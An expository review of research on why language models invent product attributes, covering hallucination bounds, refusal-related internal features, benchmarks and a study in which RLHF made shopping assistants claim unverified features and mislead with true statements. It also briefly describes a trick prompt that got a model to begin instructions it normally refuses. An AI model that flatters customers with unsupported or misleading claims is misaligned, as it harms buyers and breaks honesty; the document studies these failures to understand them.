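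Product copy leaves things out for a different reason. Sellers mention that a towel is soft, but have little reason to mention that it is scratchy. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre. They didn't study advertising, but the formula above applies to it, with r(c) high for attractive properties and close to zero for faults. Some sellers also call a scratchy towel soft, which makes the text false as well as incomplete.

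A seller's omissions are harder to interpret than a novelist's. Readers can safely assume a banana is yellow if a novelist doesn't give its colour, but a towel may be ordinary or unpleasant if the seller doesn't mention how it feels. A model that learns how towels usually feel from product copy is learning how sellers describe them, and more product copy would only reinforce this. Customer complaints, laboratory tests and independent reviews could correct it, although they are selective too, since a buyer whose zip broke has more reason to write than one whose zip worked.

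Text cannot supply a fact that nobody has recorded. If a potter makes a mug and never weighs it, its weight is not in any book or on any website. Somebody has to weigh the mug and write the number down. If the weight is already in the shop's own records, the model only needs access to them. The replica Gucci bag's specifications could be unrecorded or just unavailable to the model, since a supplier may have them.

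### Can text alone give words meaning?

Some researchers argue that the problem is more basic than missing facts, because a system trained only on text can't know what any of its words mean, including "yellow" and "heavy".

Harnad's symbol grounding problem, introduced earlier, is one source of this argument. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes it from Searle's Chinese Room, which was about understanding. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything in themselves, whether or not the machine understands them. A Chinese speaker could interpret the symbols in the dictionary, but then the meaning would come from the speaker. Harnad was concerned with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and he thought that combining them with neural networks could solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem returns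 for language models, which are neural networks that work with lists of numbers instead of symbols. If those numbers come only from text, something still has to connect them to the world.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with the thought experiment that gave both octopus papers their titles. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that no one can learn meaning from the form of language alone, since meaning connects that form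 to something outside language.

Also in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that learning language requires perception, physical action and interaction with other people as well as text. Paik and colleagues saw their colour results as support for both papers. Liu and colleagues later found that larger text-only models got most of the colours right, which weakens that support.

Current models can also give sensible advice about bears, since people have written a great deal about them. That counts against the prediction that such a system would fail when it mattered, but it doesn't settle whether the system means anything by "bear", because Bender and Koller could reply that the person on the island, not the system, gives the words their meaning.

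Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that much of a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and that meaning does not always require a link to outside objects. "Heavy", for example, is the opposite of "light" and is connected with effort, lifting and postage costs. A model whose internal states are related to one another in these ways has captured an important part of what "heavy" means.

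The colour structure that Abdou and colleagues found in small text-only models fits this view, because relations among the words preserved some of the relations among the colours. But *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the match between models' representations of colour descriptions and human colour perception peaked in the early layers, then fell by about 80% by the final layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. So a model may contain perceptual structure that has little direct effect on the words it produces.

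Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a link to the world is necessary, but argue that text can provide one. People who had seen lemons wrote about them, and that writing shaped the model, so a chain of causes connects its representation of "lemon" to actual lemons. They think the case is strongest for models that, after their initial training on text, had *preference training*, which rewards answers that people or a reward model rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they allow that some models can achieve the link in limited areas without preference training. They also argue that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for the link, and they do not claim that the models understand anything.

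### What the dispute changes for one object

The disagreement has some practical importance for properties of a kind of thing. A model with a good grasp of "canvas" and "hard" should be less likely to describe a canvas bag as having a hard shell, and one with a good grasp of "lightweight" should use the word sensibly when a product record gives the bag's weight. Researchers can test both abilities without deciding whether they amount to real understanding.

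On either side of the argument, a text-only model cannot learn an unrecorded property of a particular object. If meaning depends on relations among concepts, those relations are the same whether a particular mug weighs 300 grams or 400. If the model's connection to the world comes from people who wrote about what they saw and handled, it has no such connection to a mug that nobody has weighed or described.

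If the octopus had spent years lifting coconuts on one island, it would know from experience what "heavy" means. But it could still only guess the weight of a coconut on the other island, like the sighted shopper who has heard only the bag's name.

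## Why does a model guess confidently when it could say it does not know?

Nobody has recorded the weight of the potter's mug, so the accurate reply to a question about it is "I don't know". A language model often gives a figure in grams instead. Researchers have attributed this to the statistics of training on text, the way developers grade models, internal features that turn refusal on or off, and preference training. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Some rest on experiments that changed one thing and measured the effect, and others rest on mathematical arguments.

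### Good predictors make things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) begins by distinguishing between predicting text and stating facts. Its example is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people do write such sentences. But if a program makes up the whole sentence, that sentence will almost certainly be false. The initial training on text rewards prediction, and people then use the model to generate statements.

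The argument depends on *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the information it generates with a given probability appears about that often in real text.

New text always contains some facts that were missing from the training text, so a calibrated model has to reserve some probability for them. It can't distinguish these facts from similar falsehoods, which are far more numerous, so most of the reserved probability goes to the falsehoods.

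An estimate that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing gives the size of that reserve. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Kalai and Vempala apply the same reasoning to facts and prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of true facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

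where *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of all the lunch reports in the training text appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it reported.

The proof assumes that the training documents are independent, contain no errors and include at most one such fact each, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that the unseen claims are about equally likely to be true, so that the model can't pick out the true ones. Kalai and Vempala argue that less ideal conditions would probably make matters worse.

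They also limit the claim to arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle. It does not cover arithmetic or facts that the training text repeats. They find no clear statistical reason for a model to add things to a document in its input, because it could check a draft against the document and remove anything the document did not support. The bound can therefore explain why a model asked for a mug's weight from memory makes one up, but not why a model adds a weight to a product record that has none.

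*Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework does not define truth separately from the documents. By this standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Even a correct guess about the potter's mug would count as a hallucination, just as a correct "8 litres" is still an unsupported claim.

### Why generating is harder than judging

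Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know". They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The researchers relate generating a statement to the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Half of the test items are valid statements, in the proportions found in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

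rate of generated errors ≥ 2 · (rate of misjudged items) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that threshold.

If the judge accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each such mistake by the judge adds to the errors the model produces. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. But a calibrated model gives all the rejected statements, both valid statements and errors, the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and errors make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

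The researchers also explain why initial training keeps δ small. If a model gave too much probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to do so.

Arbitrary facts are the hardest case, because nothing distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. For these, the researchers derive a second bound, which again holds with a probability of at least 99%:

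rate of generated errors ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question is answered only once, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, *m* is 364. If a billion training examples covered birthdays and 20% of them were about people who appeared only once, the middle terms would total about one percentage point, and the model would get at least 19% wrong, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the bound would be negative and therefore useless.

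This result assumes that the right answer to each question is random, is independent of the other answers, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training data contains no errors and has the same mix of questions that users ask.

### The weight of a mug

A model cannot infer the exact weight of a particular mug from patterns in its training text, just as it cannot infer a person's birthday. Thousands of web pages repeat the weight of a popular phone, so a model has no statistical reason to get it wrong, but a small pottery's mug may appear on one page or none.

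The comparison is imperfect, because a mug's size and material narrow the range of plausible answers, and only the remaining uncertainty is arbitrary. The theory also doesn't explain every false claim about a product. The "hard shell" on the canvas bag is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call a poor-model error, where the training data was sufficient but the model handled it badly. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The company's R1 reasoning model spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

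In an invented example, the weights of a certain kind of mug are spread evenly between 250 and 450 g, and a model gives the weight of one mug as 350 g. The guess is within 10 g if the mug weighs between 340 and 360 g, which is true of one mug in ten. Any other guess between 260 and 440 g would be within 10 g just as often, but 350 g has the smallest average error, 50 g.

Calibration doesn't prevent confident wording. A model's probabilities could match the actual spread of mug weights perfectly, but "The mug weighs 350 g" reads the same whether the model gave that figure a probability of 10% or 99%, and the user normally doesn't see the probability.

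### One mark in ten is better than none

Suppose an examiner asks the model about 1,000 such mugs. Each answer within 10 g gets one mark, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets none. A model that always answers 350 g will score about 100 while making about 900 false statements, whereas one that always answers "I don't know" will make none and score 0. A range such as "between 250 and 450 g" would also score 0 if the examiner wanted a single figure.

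Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model's probabilities. Declining can be the best choice if wrong answers lose marks. They examined ten widely used benchmarks for comparing models and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

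The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused the behaviour. For that to be true, developers must have chosen training methods that improved benchmark scores, and those methods must have encouraged guessing. Both are plausible, because companies publicise their scores, but Kalai and colleagues argue for the link without testing it. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under different grading rules.

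The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment on four leading models. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code, the models answered the 4,326 questions in the SimpleQA test under different instructions about abstaining. The experiment can show whether instructions change how often a finished model guesses, but not whether earlier grading made it prone to guessing.

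The title of the 2023 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, can mislead because a finished product does not have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

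Some experimental evidence supports the role of calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts they had learned well, and this reduced hallucination. The evidence is causal because the researchers changed the calibration themselves. They also found that the weight of each term in the bound varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data, so a developer can't calculate the error rate just by counting the facts that appear once.

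### When a familiar name turns off a refusal

A general pressure to guess can't explain why the same model declines to answer one question and invents an answer to another. The difference seems to depend partly on whether the name in the question activates internal features associated with familiar names.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Chlapanis and colleagues applied to sensory features, they found one feature that was active mostly for known names and another mostly for unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, the "known" feature responded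 to the film title "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature responded to "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them directly and asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every question. When they removed the feature from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. These interventions show that the features causally affect the model's behaviour, although the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

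Strengthening the "unknown" feature also affected recall, as certain parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name then drew less on the name's representation. The model's direct reports about its knowledge were less useful, because when the researchers asked if it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays. Without the usual chat format, the model continued the text with "Pickleball", but in the chat format it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something.

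For Michael Jordan, features linked to known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-name and known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

This mechanism can fail when the model has features for a name but not for the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, Claude eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

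A product name may well have the same effect as Karpathy's name. "Gucci" is familiar and item 449172 probably isn't, so the brand might suppress a refusal that the item number alone would not. This is an inference, because neither study tested product names. Researchers could test it by asking a model for the weight of the same fictional bag under a famous brand and under an invented one.

Some of Anthropic's results did not fit the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer questions about Michael Jordan. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

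### Signals that come too late

Clues other than names can also indicate that a question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Questions in the first set had no definitive answers, those in the second came with passages that didn't contain the answer, and those in the third required several documents, one of which was missing. The last two sets resemble a shopper's question about a property that the product record omits.

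For each question, the researchers took the model's highest score for a first token that would begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that would begin a refusal. The sign of this margin, positive for an answer and negative for a refusal, matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. So the models contained information about which questions they could answer. Yet the margin favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

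The researchers then identified the parts of each network that controlled the margin, typically about 5% of those they examined. Parts in the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and parts in the later layers pushed towards refusal, often too weakly to reverse that preference. Strengthening the answer-promoting parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but strengthening the refusal-promoting parts even a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

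This causal evidence covers only the first token of a reply to a question, and only in fairly small models. But in a product description, a detail the model doesn't know may come up in the middle of a sentence, as the bag's capacity did.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a trick prompt got Claude 3.5 Haiku to start giving instructions that it would normally refuse. It stopped only at the beginning of the next sentence, and asking it to leave out punctuation made it somewhat more likely to continue. The researchers concluded that the pressure to write grammatical text can delay a refusal. The case involved a dangerous request, so it is only an analogy for product writing, but it would help explain why the Rytr review never stopped to say that the capacity was unknown.

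### A shop assistant before and after preference training

Developers use preference training partly to reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it can. But its effect depends on what the ratings reward. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how a model that advises shoppers changes when it is trained to maximise their immediate satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

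The researchers used a simulated shop called Marketplace. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and can see the prices of three options but not their specifications. The assistant has a record of up to eight attributes for each product. The researchers took the cheapest option in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of its record. In the first, the product had the feature, in the second, it lacked the feature, and in the third, the record didn't specify whether it had the feature.

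The researchers ran all 3,600 scenarios on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. A separate language model classified each reply as claiming the feature was present, claiming it was absent, or expressing uncertainty.

| Product record | Assistant's claim | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
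| Feature absent | Present | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |
| Not specified | Present | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Not specified | Absent | 16.8% | 5.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Not specified | Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% | 61.7% | 10.9% |

Before RLHF, both models admitted uncertainty in about six out of ten cases where the record had a gap. Afterwards, they did so in about one out of ten. Liang and colleagues report that RLHF increased false or unsupported positive claims more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. For Llama-3-8b, both increases were large, at 64 percentage points for unspecified features and 56 for absent ones.

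In one scenario, the customer wanted a television with an OLED display, but the record didn't specify the panel type for options A and B. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7b wrote that this information was missing. After RLHF, it instead described how the picture would look, writing that the two options "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks" and more vibrant colours, none of which was in the record.

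Had the models lost track of the facts, or had their claims stopped following them? To find out, the researchers asked each model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They call this the model's internal belief. They compared it with the claim to the customer using a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

where *r* is the correlation between the belief and the claim. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly, or consistently reverse them, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The models also made many more positive claims in cases where their internal belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly left the models' information about the products intact but weakened its connection with what they told customers.

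Comparing the same models before and after training gives causal evidence about the training's effects. "Belief" is a loose term here, because a probability on a multiple-choice answer is just one way to get information out of a model, and a different question might produce a different figure.

### Do raters reward confidence or good news?

The evaluators in the experiment were more satisfied after RLHF. More than 80% of replies received the top rating, an increase of 48%. Unverified claims also rose by 55.6%, and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8%. Both were associated with worse purchases.

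A likely reason is that evaluators rated answers before they could find out whether the claims were true. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team and the source of the trained models, tested this by changing when evaluators gave their ratings. When they rated immediately, the assistant learned to claim falsely that products had 8K resolution, and the real benefit to customers fell below zero. When they first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, the assistant learned to admit that the product didn't meet the requirement, and the benefit became positive. This is good causal evidence that the timing of ratings matters.

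The experiment is weaker evidence that raters like confident wording for its own sake. If they did, training should have increased every kind of definite claim about unspecified features. Instead, claims that the feature was absent became less common, falling from 16.8% to 5.8% in Llama-3-8b. "No, it isn't 8K" is as confident as "Yes, it is", but it disappoints the customer. This suggests that raters rewarded good news, and that confident wording came with it. Good news and confidence are hard to separate in product copy, because sellers usually want every property to sound attractive.

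The size of the effect also varies by setting. On BullshitEval, a broader test with 100 assistant roles, unverified claims by Llama-3-8b rose by only about 9.4% after the same training. Both models were small and outdated by 2025, and their training had a narrow goal. Commercial developers also train models to decline when they lack information, as Anthropic did with Claude, so preference training can make a model either more or less likely to guess.

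A prompt can have a similar effect without further training. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims on BullshitEval rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A shop's AI assistant usually has to serve both as well. Asking models to reason before replying did not reliably help, and it increased empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

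### Confidence and accuracy in newer models

Both papers by Kalai and his co-authors reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts cover one model from 2023, and they show its probabilities for the letters A to D, not how certain its sentences sound.

Liang and colleagues come closer to measuring wording. In BullshitEval scenarios where the prompt mentioned a fault in the product, GPT-4o mini had an index of 0.952 and GPT-4o an index of 0.987, which would mean their claims were almost unrelated to their internal beliefs. But the paper also lists correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 for these models, which would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87 under its own formula. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the result needs checking before anyone relies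 on it.

The available figures for a more recent model, GPT-5.5, are second-hand. OpenAI released the model in April 2026, and the website Live in the Future reports its results on a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. It answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest score on the test at the time. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If these figures are right, it answered about 38 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 5. A model can evidently score high on accuracy and still guess often, as the argument about right-or-wrong grading predicts, but one model's scores can't show that grading caused the guessing.

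A test of that kind counts whether a model answered a question or refused to. Someone writing a product description can also leave the property out. A copywriter who doesn't know what a mug weighs can describe its glaze and handle, and no reader will notice a gap. Kalai and colleagues include omitting details as a way to express uncertainty, but in their proof about grading, every reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Whether a model learns to omit the weight depends on whether raters prefer a short, accurate description to a longer one with an invented figure.

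## How often do models invent attributes when they write about or recommend products?

Models can avoid false claims about a product by leaving out details such as its weight, but they have to say something about the product to recommend it. In a 2026 study of shopping advice, models made claims that went beyond the product records they were given in about 6% to 29% of replies, depending on the kind of request. The study used deliberately difficult requests, so these figures don't describe ordinary shopping. Other studies count different things, such as faulty reasons or unfamiliar wording, and one widely reported figure of 60% isn't about products.

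### Ten models and a fixed set of product records

*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 169 conversations based on real shopping needs in 17 retail areas. Experts picked conversations in which the shopper's requirements interacted, changed or stayed unclear. In one, the deadline for a gift has passed, everything has to fit into one bag, and nobody knows what is on a hospital's list.

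Each model received the conversation and records of relevant products from a collection of 1,603. Each record had a title and, where available, a price, specifications and a description. The researchers left missing fields empty and gave the models no web access. They told the models to base their claims on evidence and to leave unknowns open. This set-up was far more favourable than Rytr's, where users supplied little more than a name.

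Experts wrote 1,328 checks for these conversations, each covering one thing that a reply should or should not do. "Core" checks cover the basic requirements, including whether the evidence supports the claims about a product. "Excellence" checks cover especially helpful advice, and "Safety" checks cover possible risks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the ten models tested, also marked the replies. A human expert reviewed its 13,280 labels and agreed with all but 41, but with only one reviewer, it is unclear whether another would have agreed. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 95.9% of the Core checks, Claude Opus 5 passed 89.0%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the smallest model, passed 68.9%.

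With help from an AI system, the researchers assigned one main cause to each failed Core check. In the largest group, 30.8% of failures, the model made claims about the product itself that the supplied records did not support. In another 22.1%, the model promised that the product would suit the particular shopper when the records only stated a related attribute. For example, a record that lists a bag's weight doesn't support telling someone with a sore shoulder that they can carry the bag all day. Every model made both kinds of error.

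The 30.8% is the share of failures, not of replies, that unsupported product claims caused. It mostly reflects the weaker models, since the three Qwen3.5 models produced more than half of all failures, judging by the Core scores. The ten models failed about 14% of Core checks on average, so unsupported product claims caused failure on roughly 4% of all Core checks. The 4% doesn't measure how many product claims were unsupported, because many Core checks test something else, such as whether the reply addressed the right goal.

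Dai and colleagues also report how many replies contained each error in eight overlapping types of conversation, with every model and case counting equally.

| Type of conversation | Replies with unsupported product claims | Replies with unjustified promises of suitability |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper updates a requirement | 29.2% | 8.5% |
| Several requirements interact | 21.5% | 14.5% |
| The model must combine information from the conversation | 20.4% | 10.7% |
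| A decisive fact is unknown | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| One choice depends on another | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| The same shopping task continues | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| The shopper switches to another task | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| An earlier need may have expired | 5.6% | 6.2% |

When a decisive fact was unknown, 5.3% of replies treated an open question about the shopper's needs or situation as settled, while 19.4% claimed more about a product than its record supported. Unsupported product claims were most common when the shopper updated a requirement. This may be because the model then had to justify a product on a point that its record did not cover, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

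The study partly separates product attributes from other facts. Unsupported "transaction facts", a label that suggests matters such as price and delivery, made up 5.5% of the failures. Another 10.0% were identity mismatches, in which the model apparently used evidence about the wrong product. However, the 30.8% covers every kind of claim about the product itself, so it would include both an invented fabric and an invented battery life. The study does not report how many of these claims were physical or sensory, or whether any were about compatibility.

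### Checking the reasons for a recommendation

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had models search the web for products, whereas CARTBench limited them to the records they received. Researchers at ByteDance assembled 145 shopping questions with the help of 35 experts. For each question, a model had to name suitable products and explain how each one met each of the shopper's requirements.

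One of their measures, "rationale validity", is the share of these explanations accepted by a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They told the judge to reject any explanation that contained incorrect or fabricated information, even if the product met the requirement. If a model rightly recommended a canvas bag for being soft but made up its weight, the judge should therefore reject the explanation.

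| Who wrote the explanations | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.73% |
| Human experts | 90.96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.98% |
| Trained human annotators | 85.17% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 83.07% |
| Grok 4 | 81.77% |
| GPT-4o | 74.31% |

GPT-5's 7.65% failure rate covers explanations rejected for faulty logic as well as false facts. The published scores don't separate the two, so they don't show how often GPT-5 invented specifications. The judge also makes mistakes, and it disagreed with people on 5.5% of individual decisions about the reports, which is not much lower than GPT-5's whole failure rate. Such mistakes may also explain part of the experts' 9%. The small gap between GPT-5 and the experts therefore means little, but GPT-4o's failure rate of nearly 26% is too high to be explained by the judge's mistakes.

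More searching did not always help. ChatGPT Deep Research, which browses many pages before writing a report, had fewer explanations accepted than GPT-5 with ordinary search tools. Tou and colleagues suggest that combining a large amount of evidence may make explanations less factually reliable. Accurate explanations also did not guarantee good choices, as the products GPT-5 recommended met only 48.67% of the requirements on average.

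ShoppingComp doesn't separate physical attributes from others. In one of its questions, the shopper wants a monitor that has certain connections, copes with strong sunlight and fits on a desk 60 cm deep, and an error about any of these counts the same. Smell and texture matter a great deal in beauty and personal care, the largest category with 44 questions, but the category has no separate score for explanations. A model can handle a physical property when a page supplies it. In the monitor question, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected one monitor because, according to the product page, its stand was too deep for the desk.

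A model can also mislead a shopper by leaving out a physical fact, which a check for false specifications would not catch. One shopper who wanted a microwave oven mentioned using stainless-steel baking pans, which can cause dangerous sparks in microwave mode. ChatGPT Deep Research recommended an oven but did not warn about metal. On 48 questions with similar hidden dangers, GPT-5 gave a safe answer 36.67% of the time, compared with 77.08% for the experts.

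### A score that barely moves when the material is wrong

Product descriptions are a simpler test than shopping advice because the model only has to turn a list of features into a paragraph. *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance* (Sagae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at Amazon for this purpose. Its 7,047 rows cover 5,145 products, each with the seller's title, list of features and description.

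The researchers gave Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, a product's title, features and category, and asked for a description of up to 125 words based on the features. They compared the result with the seller's description using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. No person or model checked individual claims. The average score for "veracity", meaning true and complete facts, was 0.9488 for precision and 0.9504 for recall, out of 1.

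BERTScore represents each token as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. To calculate precision, it finds the most similar token in the seller's text for each token in the model's text, and averages the similarities:

precision = (sum of each generated token's best similarity) / (number of generated tokens)

Recall does the same in the other direction, starting from the seller's tokens.

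Suppose that a model copies a seller's 120-token description of a handbag but changes "canvas" to "leather". Both words name bag materials and appear in the same place in the sentence, so their similarity might be 0.85. Ignoring small effects on the neighbouring words, precision falls from 1 to

(119 + 0.85) / 120 = 0.99875

The highest precision of any description in the study was 0.9709, so this invented description would outscore all of them despite getting the material wrong. An accurate description in different words would score lower because fewer of its tokens would match exactly.

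A model can even score lower on this measure for following its source. Sagae and colleagues noticed that some sellers wrote about benefits, such as helping "active thinking", while the model kept to listed features, such as "made with safe parts". In such a case, the source supports the model's text, but the text is less similar to the seller's description. A model that invented a typical selling point could score higher if the seller had used the same one.

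The prompt also included an adjective from the search that had found the product, such as "solid" or "inexpensive". A search engine may return a product for "solid" even if nothing in the record shows that it is solid. In that case, a model that repeated the word from the prompt would be making an unsupported claim.

Sagae and colleagues report that some descriptions contained hallucinated words, but not how many, and the score does not distinguish a wrong texture from a wrong price. They acknowledge that sellers' descriptions have flaws and biases, and suggest using language models as judges instead. The collection would suit a better test, in which a judge compares every claim in a generated description with the listed features.

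### Where the 60% figure comes from

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), by computer scientists at the University of California San Diego, found that models hallucinated on 60.33% of questions about events after their *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which their training data ends. The university's own account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says the questions were about news. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* instead reported that AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products".

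Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they had collected 2,801 political articles from outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. They used software to produce a negated version of each article's description, then checked the negated versions by hand. A model received one description at a time and judged whether it was true or false, so its errors could be counted with an answer key rather than by a human marker. The models wrote no descriptions themselves, so they had no chance to invent an attribute.

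The published figure of 60.33% may be the average share of true political news that three small models wrongly rejected. In the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the models correctly accepted 75%, 35% and 9% of the real news items from after their cutoffs, which gives an average error rate of exactly 60.33%.

One of the three, Phi-3-mini, called nearly everything false, whether the news was real or negated. That looks more like a bias toward answering "false" than like confabulation. The models did little better on news from before their cutoffs, where the same calculation gives an error rate of about 55%. The 60% figure therefore shouldn't appear in any estimate of how often chatbots make up product details.

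### Effects on buyers

The same project tested whether AI-written summaries of product reviews affect people's willingness to buy. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego, participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. The published paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

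The researchers deliberately used summaries that had wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews into positive ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a change can affect people's stated choices, but it doesn't show what a typical summary does. In the first version's tests, four models summarised 1,000 reviews of electronics, and only about 4% of each model's summaries made this change. Summaries more often turned positive reviews into neutral ones.

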